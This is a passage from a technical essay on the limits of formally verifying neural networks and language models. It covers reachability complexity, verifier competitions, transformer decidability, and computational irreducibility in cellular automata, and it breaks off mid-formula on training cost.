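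The claim was right, but both halves of the proof had gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired them. To show that reachability is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the harmful input itself as the certificate. They did not show that at least one harmful input is short enough to write down, and a real number can have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU. The revised and expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also proves that whenever a harmful input exists, a reasonably short one does too.

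It is easier to demonstrate that a network is dangerous than that it is safe. Anyone who finds a harmful input can share it, and others can confirm the harm by running the network once. As far as anyone knows, the claim that *no* permitted input is harmful has no short certificate in general, meaning a short proof that can be checked quickly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding this claim is coNP-complete even for networks four neurons wide. coNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

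### Turning a logical clause into a ReLU

The other half of the proof shows that reachability is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

$$(A \vee B \vee \neg C) \wedge (\neg A \vee C \vee D) \wedge (\neg B \vee \neg C \vee \neg D).$$

Each bracket is a clause, and each entry is a literal, which is a variable or its negation. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

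Write 1 for true and 0 for false, use small letters for the resulting numbers, and replace $\neg A$ with $1-a$. A single ReLU then computes a clause with literals $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$:

$$\mathrm{or}(\ell_1, \ell_2, \ell_3) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \ell_1 - \ell_2 - \ell_3).$$

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and outputs 1, so the result is 0. If one literal is 1, the ReLU receives 0 and the result is 1. If two or three are 1, the ReLU receives a negative number and outputs 0, so the result is again 1. The middle clause of the example becomes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - c - d)$. On inputs of 0 and 1, this is 0 only when $a = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = 0$, the one combination that makes the clause false.

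A last neuron counts the satisfied clauses. The input $(a, b, c, d) = (1, 1, 1, 0)$ gives 3, so it satisfies the formula, while $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ gives only 2. Determining whether the network can output 3 therefore determines whether the formula has a solution. The same construction works for a thousand clauses.

However, this works only if the inputs are 0 or 1. Setting every input to ½ makes every clause come out as 1, so even a contradictory formula would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions with an extra component, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$ for a small $\varepsilon$. They intended its output to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only for inputs near 0 or 1, but at $x = 2\varepsilon$ it is 0, so that input passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

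$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is 0 only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Katz and colleagues corrected this half of their proof in a different way in an extended version of their paper.

Simplifying the network doesn't make reachability much easier to decide. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. Sälzer and Lange conclude that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness.

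Practical networks do meet the conditions of the hardness theorem, but it does not follow that they are hard to check. NP-hardness is a property of a whole family of questions, and a few contrived members can make the family hard. Sälzer and Lange also prove that reachability takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs, $k$, has a fixed limit. For a large network, this could still be a long time, because the running time may include a factor as large as $2^k$. But the result means that the hardness theorem gives no minimum running time for any particular network. These proofs do not address whether training tends to produce networks that resemble hard formulas.

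### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not imply that exact checking takes exponential time, so people relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), to argue that it does. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes ETH as the claim that the worst-case time for solving satisfiability problems is exponential. More exactly, it held that for some constant $\delta > 0$, every method for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest formulas with $n$ variables.

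The single-layer construction turns a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network with $2n + m$ ReLUs. If ETH holds, solving formulas takes time exponential in $n$ even when they have only a constant number of clauses per variable. The networks built from these formulas have a number of ReLUs proportional to $n$, so checking them exactly would take time exponential in the number of ReLUs.

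Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) removed this support in October 2026 by refuting ETH with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, and the result is formalized in the proof checker Lean. On October 26, OpenAI announced a refutation by its own model. Anthropic's algorithm also counts the solutions, which for a network built from clauses are the 0-or-1 inputs that produce the specified output.

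The refutation doesn't affect NP-completeness. Unless P equals NP, which is still open, no polynomial-time method can solve every reachability problem. But a method can be slower than polynomial and still much faster than exponential. One that took $2^{\sqrt{k}}$ steps for $k$ ReLUs could check a network with 2,500 ReLUs in about $10^{15}$ steps, which is feasible on a large computer, while $2^{2500}$ steps are not. Nobody has such a method for networks, but people can no longer cite ETH as a reason why it can't exist.

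The new algorithm also doesn't directly provide a faster verifier. Translating a network and its weights into a logical formula takes many variables per ReLU, so an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than the number of variables may still be greater than $k$. OpenAI's algorithm gives no practical gain even for 3-SAT itself. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

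### What verifiers can handle

ETH concerns the hardest cases, and verifiers often do much better than those cases suggest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest, which that year had 25 benchmarks and seven ranked tools, with α,β-CROWN finishing first. Each tool ran on one rented cloud machine with at most one graphics processor. Each benchmark had a total time limit of six hours, so one with 100 questions allowed an average of 3.6 minutes per question. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next contest for July 2026 in Lisbon.

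The benchmarks vary widely in size. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. VGG-16, an image classifier that at least four of the seven tools attempted, has about 138 million weights. That is very large for formal verification but far smaller than a large language model, which can have a trillion weights.

Verifiers can attempt a network with 138 million weights, even though 300 ReLUs already have $10^{90}$ patterns, because most patterns never occur. A ReLU is unstable if some permitted inputs make it active and others make it inactive, and only unstable ReLUs add cases. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, limiting the reading to between 2 and 3 leaves the first always active and the second always inactive, so there is only one case to check. Tools such as α,β-CROWN calculate limits on the input to each ReLU, and split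 a ReLU into its two cases only when these limits do not show that it is always active or always inactive. According to Bournez and colleagues, the number of unstable neurons governs the cost of complete verifiers in practice.

The difficulty therefore depends on the question as much as on the network. A common question is whether small changes to a particular photograph can change its label. Many ReLUs are stable across the tiny region of permitted inputs, but a proof covers only that region. Asking the same question about every possible image would leave far more ReLUs unstable, so a verifier's success on VGG-16 is not evidence that it could rule out a hazard across all the inputs VGG-16 may receive.

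The competition's format also requires the hazard to be written as a set of inequalities on numbers, which works for the hazards of a pump or an aircraft but not for one such as "helps a user build a weapon".

NNV, which came fifth, also has a method that works better on large networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. This trade-off is sensible for many purposes, but the method doesn't settle the exact question.

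### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention in each layer to combine information from different positions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask when a checker can determine whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one text. An encoder reads a text and gives a verdict without writing anything. If "accepts" means "gives a harmful output", their question is the hazard question for a single reading of a text.

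For idealized transformers, which read texts of any length and calculate with numbers of any size, the question is undecidable. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which neighboring tiles must match and solutions can be arbitrarily large. The question remains undecidable even if the arithmetic is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

Real chips use a fixed number of bits for each number, which makes the question decidable. This is partly because a transformer has to represent each token's position as a number. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position codes, so they eventually repeat in a long text.

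Solving the problem can still take an extreme amount of time. For transformers with fixed-width arithmetic, it is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can therefore solve every case. Unlike the old claim about ReLU networks, this conclusion does not depend on ETH, or even on P being different from NP. It rests on a long-established proof that programs can solve more problems in exponential time than in polynomial time.

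A limit on the length of the text also makes the question decidable, and its complexity depends on how the limit is written. If the limit is written in ordinary digits, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, because "1,000,000" takes only seven digits but allows a million tokens. If the size of the problem includes the full length of the permitted text, the problem is NP-complete. The second measure seems fairer for a deployed model, since its operator has to provide memory for the whole text.

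Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, though they add that many existing methods for transformers are unsound as well as incomplete.

### Feeding the output back

The cases so far involve a network that runs once per input. But a pump controller runs repeatedly, and each dose affects the next reading. A language model also runs in a loop, adding each new token to its text and processing the extended text to produce the next one. A single pass always stops, but a loop may run forever, so questions about its behavior can again be undecidable.

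Bournez and colleagues show how little it takes. Their networks are only four neurons wide and turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become the next input. For any Turing machine, they construct such a network that simulates it. They store the tape, the machine's memory, as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{3}{64} = \tfrac{31}{64}.$$

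To move along the tape, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the leading digit, which leaves $\tfrac{15}{16}$, the code for 1, 1. Since the digits 0 and 2 never occur, there is a gap between fractions that start with 1 and those that start with 3, so a few ReLUs can distinguish them. Most fractions are not valid codes, and verifiers check whole regions of inputs, so Bournez and colleagues use the fourth number as a flag. It rises above zero as soon as the network reads an invalid digit and stays above zero from then on.

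Reachability is undecidable when the number of repetitions is unlimited, and NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete when it is limited, depending on how the limit is encoded. Restricting the network to four neurons per layer does not change these results.

But the construction needs exact arithmetic. Every move multiplies any rounding error by 4, and a 32-bit fraction holds only 16 digits in base 4, so a chip using such fractions can represent only 16 cells of the endless tape. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, though they have not proved it. They acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

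Memory is the crucial issue for language models. A model can read only a fixed number of tokens at a time, called its context window. Li and Wang (2025) prove in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if its window is long enough. The transformer uses the window as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end, so that it cycles repeatedly through the simulated tape. With a window of a given length, such a transformer can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute with a proportional amount of memory.

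That paper's title overstates this result. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that lengthening the context window for longer inputs amounts to using a different model each time. They reviewed the papers that claim Turing-completeness for transformers and found that most of them lengthen the window, increase the precision, or both. A deployed model keeps both fixed, and according to Cui and colleagues, its computational power depends mainly on what the surrounding software does when the text no longer fits in the window.

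If the software replaces older text with a summary, as some coding assistants do, the whole system has a constant amount of memory, however long it runs. It cannot check whether an arbitrarily long string is a palindrome. If the software instead keeps the full text as a queue, reading from the front and adding one token at the end for each token it removes, the system has memory proportional to its input. A window of two tokens is enough for this. If the model can read and write an unlimited external memory, the system is Turing-complete. Standard theorems about machines with these amounts of memory show which hazard questions a checker can decide.

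| Software around the model | Memory | Will this prompt lead to harm? | Will any prompt, of any length, lead to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizes older text | Constant | Decidable | Decidable |
| Keeps a queue, one token out and one in | Proportional to the prompt | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Unlimited external memory | Unlimited | Undecidable | Undecidable |

A property can be decidable here and still be impractical to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context window of 1,000 tokens can hold $10^{5000}$ different texts, and a checker might have to consider a large share of them. The bottom row also assumes unlimited storage. No real agent has that, but one that can write files and run programs still has far too many possible states to check. Cui and colleagues add that if the software lets the model run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete regardless of the transformer.

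An experiment with a real model shows that this kind of undecidability comes from text that can grow without limit. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) translates a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules. Each rule specifies what to add to the end of a text after reading the two symbols at the front. The researchers wrote a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply these rules, and confirmed that it applied all of them correctly. Some rules add two symbols while the system removes only one, so the text can keep growing. If each rule added only one symbol, the text could not grow, and the system would be no more powerful than the queue in the table.

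Schuurmans and colleagues therefore know exactly what the model will do at every step of the simulation, but no procedure can determine for every starting text whether the process will ever stop. Better knowledge of the weights would not change this, because the difficulty comes entirely from repeating, without limit, steps that people already understand.

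## Computational irreducibility and experiments on cellular automata

Computational irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to predict a process, not whether its outcome is decidable. Stephen Wolfram developed the idea from experiments on cellular automata, in which rows of cells all follow one simple rule, and later applied it to small models of machine learning. Cellular automata are much simpler than neural networks, so we can work out exactly which predictions irreducibility rules out and which it allows.

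### Elementary rules and Wolfram's four classes

John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s as a possible model of self-reproduction. Wolfram studied the simplest kind, called elementary, in which each cell is either white (0) or black (1). At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ elementary rules. Five of them matter here:

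| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The eight outputs, read as a binary number, give the rule its name. For example, 00011110 is 30.

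Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their long-run behavior. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state whatever the starting row, and class 2 rules produce periodic or nested patterns. Class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules mix regular and irregular behavior, with small structures that move and collide. Wolfram conjectured that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that there is no agreed procedure for assigning a rule to a class.

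A rule can produce random-looking patterns and still be reducible. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses rule 90 as its example of class 3. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbors is black. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. This replaces about a million updates with one comparison, and similar shortcuts work for any number of steps.

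Rule 30 has no known shortcut of this kind. From a single black cell, its center column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for proofs that settle basic questions about this column, such as whether it ever becomes periodic. Another question is whether finding its $n$th cell takes work at least proportional to $n$. Proving that it does would still be a fairly weak result, because running the rule for $n$ steps takes on the order of $n^2$ updates. For the millionth cell, the proof would not rule out a method about a million times faster than simulation.

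### A definition that rests on a conjecture

Wolfram, as quoted by Tabatabaei Ghomi, defines a system as irreducible if predicting it takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram doesn't explain exactly what counts as a step or prove the claim.

Wolfram derives irreducibility from the Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, the relevant part is the conjecture that any process that doesn't settle into a constant or oscillating pattern is a universal Turing machine, able to carry out any computation. The reasoning is that if a process is as powerful as any computer used to predict it, no computer can systematically find the outcome before the process reaches it. In *Intrinsic limits in science*, a note in *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram compares irreducibility to the limits that Gödel's theorem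 sets in mathematics, though the principle, unlike Gödel's theorem, has not been proved.

Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld infer that it is therefore irreducible, and they knew of no other elementary rule with such a proof. Whether the inference holds depends on the definition of irreducibility. Universality means that *some* starting rows make rule 110 carry out long computations, possibly including ones that nobody can shorten. It doesn't show whether the computation from a particular starting row, such as a single black cell, can be shortened. In their longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld avoid this gap by treating "irreducible" and "undecidable" as interchangeable. That works for questions about unlimited time, but it leaves out how much computation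 a prediction takes, which is what matters for a training run.

### Attempts at an exact definition

Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways to make Wolfram's idea precise. The one closest to Wolfram's own writing treats irreducibility as a case of the halting problem. On this version, a universal automaton is unpredictable because no single procedure can tell for every starting row whether the automaton will halt. This has the same weakness as the argument from Rice's theorem, since different procedures could still succeed for different automata or for large families of starting rows.

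On another reading, a process is irreducible if no formula gives its outcome directly. Tabatabaei Ghomi shows why this is too weak with the example of bacteria that all divide once per generation. To cover 30 generations, a program that adds one bacterium for each existing one needs about a billion additions, while a program that doubles the total each generation needs 30 doublings. The second program would be much faster than the first even if nobody had discovered the formula $2^n$.

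Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) make the most careful attempt to define irreducibility, in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They first considered calling an automaton irreducible if no program that computes its $n$th row for every $n$ can do so in less time than the roughly $n^2$ steps a simulation takes. They rejected this as incomplete, because a program might take just as long while doing something entirely different from simulation. Their final definition also requires every program that computes the rows to pass through something close to each earlier row in turn, where "close" means that a short extra computation recovers the real row. They prove that if an automaton meets this definition, no program can be faster than the most efficient step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor.

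Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, loosened the limit on the extra computation. Row $n$ can have $2n+1$ cells, so writing it down takes a number of steps proportional to $n$, which the original limit did not allow. Zwirn also distinguished strong irreducibility, which requires the full computation for every $n$, from ordinary irreducibility, which requires it only for infinitely many $n$. A process could therefore be irreducible in the ordinary sense even if the computation were trivial for every second $n$.

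Nobody has shown that a familiar process meets these definitions. Zwirn and Delahaye listed rules 30 and 110 as candidates, along with the $n$th prime number and $2^n$ written in base 10. The last two are poor candidates. Squaring 2 ten times gives $2^{1024}$ without computing most of the powers in between, and Zwirn made the same point about powers of 3 in a later paper. Mathematicians can also count the primes below a limit without listing them all. These examples show that a process can easily seem to require every step when it doesn't, though they don't show that rule 30 has a shortcut.

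For prediction, the requirement about running time matters more than the one about the path, but it has two gaps that affect the argument about neural networks. The first is that it ignores constant factors. A process would still count as irreducible if a method could always predict its outcome in a thousandth of the steps, yet that method would shorten a 30-day computation to about 43 minutes.

The second gap is that the definition covers an endless series of cases, not a single finite computation. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any one result is always a program that just prints it. Somebody has to know the result before they can write that program, so it doesn't help a forecaster, but its existence means that "this training run is irreducible" has no exact meaning under their definition. A meaningful version would have to concern a whole family of runs, such as runs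 of every length, or count the computation needed to find the shortcut as well as to use it.

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, take the opposite view, that irreducibility should apply to a machine with one fixed input, so they set aside the standard measures of running time. They also suggest reading Wolfram's principle as the claim that in general nobody knows a shortcut, not that none exists. This reading is easier to defend, but it can't support the claim that prediction is impossible.

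### Computations with no large shortcut

The time hierarchy theorem proves one part of the irreducibility conjecture, that some computations have no large shortcut. For inputs of length $n$, it implies that some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps but not in $n^2$ steps.

The proof resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose a program $D$ receives the code of another program $M$, runs $M$ on that same code for $n^2$ steps, and outputs the opposite of $M$'s answer. The simulation adds some overhead, but $D$ still finishes within about $n^2 \log^2 n$ steps. Now suppose $M$ could solve the same problem as $D$ in only $n^2$ steps. Given the code of $M$, $D$ would output the opposite of $M$'s answer, so $M$ would be wrong about that input, and therefore no such $M$ can exist.

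Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by much more than a factor of $\log^2 n$ across everything it may run. This rules out a method that predicts every program much faster than running it. But the theorem does not identify any natural process that lacks a shortcut. The problem that $D$ solves was constructed only to contradict faster programs, and nothing connects it with rule 30 or gradient descent. Inferring "no shortcut for this process" from "no general shortcut" is the same mistake that people make with Rice's theorem.

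### Trying to outrun small Turing machines

Without proofs about particular processes, researchers can still look for shortcuts and count how often they find them. Zenil and colleagues did this for Turing machines with three states and two symbols. They ran each of the 2,985,984 such machines in their setup on the inputs 0 to 20 for up to 1,000 steps. Some machines had not stopped on the larger inputs by then. They gave the results they had to a program that looks for formulas behind sequences of whole numbers, and the program had to fill in the missing outputs, running times and amounts of tape used.

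After removing mirror-image duplicates, the researchers had 1,684 cases. In the first round, the predictor got 45 wrong and missed values in another 108. They then improved the predictor by concentrating it on the later values, and ran the machines for up to two million steps to check it. Only eight cases, or 0.47%, then remained without a shortcut, and none of the predictions was wrong. These eight machines used the most time and tape, and one ran for 894,481,409 steps before it stopped.

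The researchers also tried machines with four states. They drew a random sample of 56 million and selected 30,955 machines with missing values. The predictor failed on 69 of these (0.22%) in the first round. However, the sample included only machines whose early outputs matched functions that machines with two or three states can also compute, which probably made them easier to predict than typical four-state machines.

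The failures don't establish irreducibility either, because the predictor can miss a shortcut that exists. For one four-state machine, the running times at every second input included 19, 59, 179, 539, 1,619, 4,859 and 14,579. Each number is three times the last plus 2, which correctly gives 43,739 as the next. The predictor gave 45,925, apparently because the first number in the series, 5, did not fit the pattern. In other cases, the researchers found that converting binary outputs to decimal had hidden a pattern that was obvious in binary.

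The experiment therefore measures how well one predictor did on very small machines, most of which behave simply. It still shows that people can often forecast long computations from shorter ones by the same machine, much as developers use scaling laws to extrapolate from small networks to large ones. The predictor's eight failures are a reason for caution, because they occurred on the machines that did the most computation.

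### Rule 146 in groups of three

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a different kind of shortcut. They gave up on predicting every cell and asked whether a summary of the row follows a simple rule of its own. To get the summary, they divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replace each block with a single coarse cell. Write $P$ for this replacement, $f_A$ for one step of the original rule and $f_B$ for one step of the coarse rule. The coarse-graining is valid if every starting row $a$ satisfies

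$$P(f_A^N(a)) = f_B(P(a)).$$

In other words, running the original rule for $N$ steps and then summarizing must give exactly the same result as summarizing first and then running the coarse rule for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude the useless case in which $P$ turns every block into the same value.

Their main example is rule 146, a class 3 rule whose patterns look random. They group its cells in threes and make a coarse cell black only if all three cells are black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, a class 1 rule that keeps a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbors are black.

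The table of outputs above is enough to prove this. Under rule 146, a cell becomes black only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. Suppose three cells in a row have just become black.

1. If the first came from 100, the cells above the second start with 00, so they must be 001. The cells above the third then start with 01, but 010 and 011 both give white.
2. If the first came from 001, the cells above the second start with 01, so the second cell would be white.
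3. The first must therefore have come from 111. The cells above the second then start with 11, so they must be 111 too, and the same is true of the third.

Three adjacent black cells can therefore come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, seven two steps earlier, and nine three steps earlier. Conversely, nine adjacent black cells always leave the middle three black after three steps. These nine cells are the block and its two neighboring blocks, so a block is all black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbors were all black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128.

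This makes forecasts possible. A run of 300 black cells that fills 100 blocks, with white cells on both sides, loses one block at each end every three steps, so no solid block is left after 150 steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld also replaced one block in the starting row with another that counts as white in the summary. The change spread through the detailed pattern without limit but did not affect the summary.

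When the coarse-graining is valid, such a prediction can be trusted for all starting rows and any number of steps, though Zenil and colleagues doubt this. The new value of a block depends only on the $3N$ cells in it and its two neighboring blocks, so checking all $2^{3N}$ combinations of those cells proves the result. For rule 146 with blocks of three cells, there are 512 combinations.

Yet the forecast soon becomes uninformative. Once the solid blocks have gone, the summary stays white forever, while the cells underneath keep producing their random-looking pattern. The summary is still correct, but it shows only that no block is entirely black.

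### What the 240 coarse-grained rules include

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules from all four classes. Some of these coarse-grainings are much more useful than others.

Some coarse-grainings are clearly useful. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the cell ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-color automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

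Other coarse-grainings discard very little. Rule 110 has 64 possible blocks of six cells, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce these only to 63 kinds. With blocks of 12 cells, they eliminated 1,131 of 4,096. These mergers remove only distinctions that make no lasting difference, so the coarse rule is as complex as the original. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that leaving out blocks that can't recur also reduces the work of simulating rule 110, but only by a constant factor for any given block size. Wolfram calls such savings "superficial reducibility".

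The coarse-graining of rule 110 by rule 0 is at the other extreme, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. Rule 0 turns every cell white after one step. They make a block of five cells black if it reads 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every coarse cell is white after the first step. Under rule 110, a black cell between two white ones can come only from 11100. The three cells above the middle white cell of 01010 would therefore have to be 100 because of the black cell on its left, and 111 because of the one on its right.

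They looked for a better example among other universal automata and found one in a 14-state automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. It has a coarse version with four states in which every cell keeps its value. The coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure, but nothing that changes. The example therefore shows that a universal system can have predictable features that are more interesting than the absence of a particular pattern, but it does not show that the system's most important features are predictable.

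Weeks, Polack and Stepney address this difference in quality in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*. They use mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, to relate valid coarse-grainings to the structures that emerge in an automaton. Some further measure of this kind is necessary because a summary can pass Israeli and Goldenfeld's test without capturing those structures.

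### The sixteen rules that resisted

Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or for their mirror images and color reversals, 16 rules in all. They suspected that they had failed for lack of computing power rather than because these rules were special. They argued that the table for large blocks is enormous but highly structured, since a short program can generate it from the original eight outputs. They also tested thousands of randomly generated automata with larger alphabets and found that rules with simpler descriptions were more likely to have a valid coarse-graining. From this they conjectured that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale.

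A faster search still found no way to coarse-grain the 16 elementary rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not. They had tried every possible two-color summary only for blocks of up to four cells. At one millisecond per candidate, their method would have taken about $10^{28}$ years for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, completed the search for blocks of seven on a laptop by abandoning each candidate as soon as part of it failed. They found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five or six cells. Whether the 16 rules can be coarse-grained at all remained an open question.

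The list does not exactly match Wolfram's classes. It includes rule 154, which is in class 2 and so is supposed to be easy to predict, but omits rule 110, which is universal. Failing to find a coarse-graining is therefore not a reliable sign of irreducibility.

The 16 resistant rules can all produce any pattern. Under rule 30, changing the left-hand cell of any three always changes the output, so one can start from any pattern and work backward, one cell at a time, to a row that produces it. Repeating the process gives a starting row that leads to the pattern after any chosen number of steps. The same is true of the other 15 rules, with left and right exchanged for some. The method that reduced rule 110 to rule 0 depends on some patterns being impossible, so it can never work for these rules, however large the blocks. A more informative coarse-graining might still exist.

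### Whether irreducibility rules out prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses these results in a more general argument. Some philosophers, notably Mark Bedau, define emergent phenomena as those that people can derive only by simulation, and cite irreducibility as the reason simulation is necessary. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that irreducibility rules out prediction only if predictions must meet maximal standards. If irreducibility is defined in terms of halting, it rules out only a single method that works in all cases. If it is defined in terms of running time, it rules out shortcuts only as time becomes unlimited. If it means that prediction is NP-hard, it rules out only exact answers. Coarse-graining shows that irreducibility can disappear when people accept less detail.

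Real predictions are never perfect, so forecasters grade them, for example with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities given in each forecast and averages the sums over all forecasts. For yes-or-no questions it runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, two weather forecasters are both right on 60% of days. The one who claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and the one who claims 90% scores 0.66. Both are far from perfect, but their forecasts have some value, and the first forecaster's are clearly better. This creates a dilemma for defenders of Bedau's view. Requiring perfect prediction would make every natural process unpredictable, so the word "emergent" would not distinguish some natural processes from others, but if imperfect prediction is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a process is unpredictable.

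This is a strong reply to the claim that irreducibility makes prediction impossible in general, but parts of it go too far. Lower limits on running time can take effect after a finite number of steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi compares two programs for counting bacteria, and the one that is slower in the long run is faster only until the tenth generation. A training run of a million updates might likewise be well past the point where such a limit takes effect. Also, although many NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions, for others even a rough approximation is NP-hard to find.

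A more serious difficulty is that the summary people can predict may not be the one they care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge this, concluding that the system determines which summaries are valid and that people can choose only among those. Someone who needs to know whether a particular cell of rule 146 will be black learns almost nothing from knowing that its block won't be *all* black.

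Accepting less precision also doesn't help much with a yes-or-no question, because the answer has no coarser version. A forecaster can give a probability instead, but this may be worthless. If the center column of rule 30 is black half the time and has no usable pattern, the best forecast for a distant cell is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument shows that irreducibility does not guarantee failure, but it does not show that any particular forecast will succeed.

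Some yes-or-no questions about these automata can still be answered with certainty. Suppose that three adjacent black cells represent a harmful event. Under rule 146, they can appear after the start only if the starting row has at least five adjacent black cells. If a check of that row finds no such run, the harmful event will never happen after the start, even though the rest of the pattern looks random. If the harmful event is 01010 and the rule is 110, the rule itself prevents the pattern from appearing from the first step onward, so nobody needs to check the starting row. The coarse-graining that Israeli and Goldenfeld called trivial would then provide the prediction people wanted.

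Rule 30 alone never guarantees that a harmful pattern will not appear, because every pattern can arise from some starting row. Excluding a harmful pattern therefore also requires information about the starting row. When that row has a single black cell, no known method can do this for every pattern and for all time.

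## Whether training itself has shortcuts

To predict what a network will learn from only its architecture and data, someone must first work out the weights that training will produce. If they also have the seed, the number that determines all the software's random choices, they can always find these weights by running the training. So anyone who claims that nobody can derive the final weights must mean that nobody can derive them with less computation than training takes.

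*Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes dynamical systems whose long-term behavior is undecidable. That result does not apply to a training run, because the run stops after a fixed number of updates.

### What a run costs

For language models, a common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

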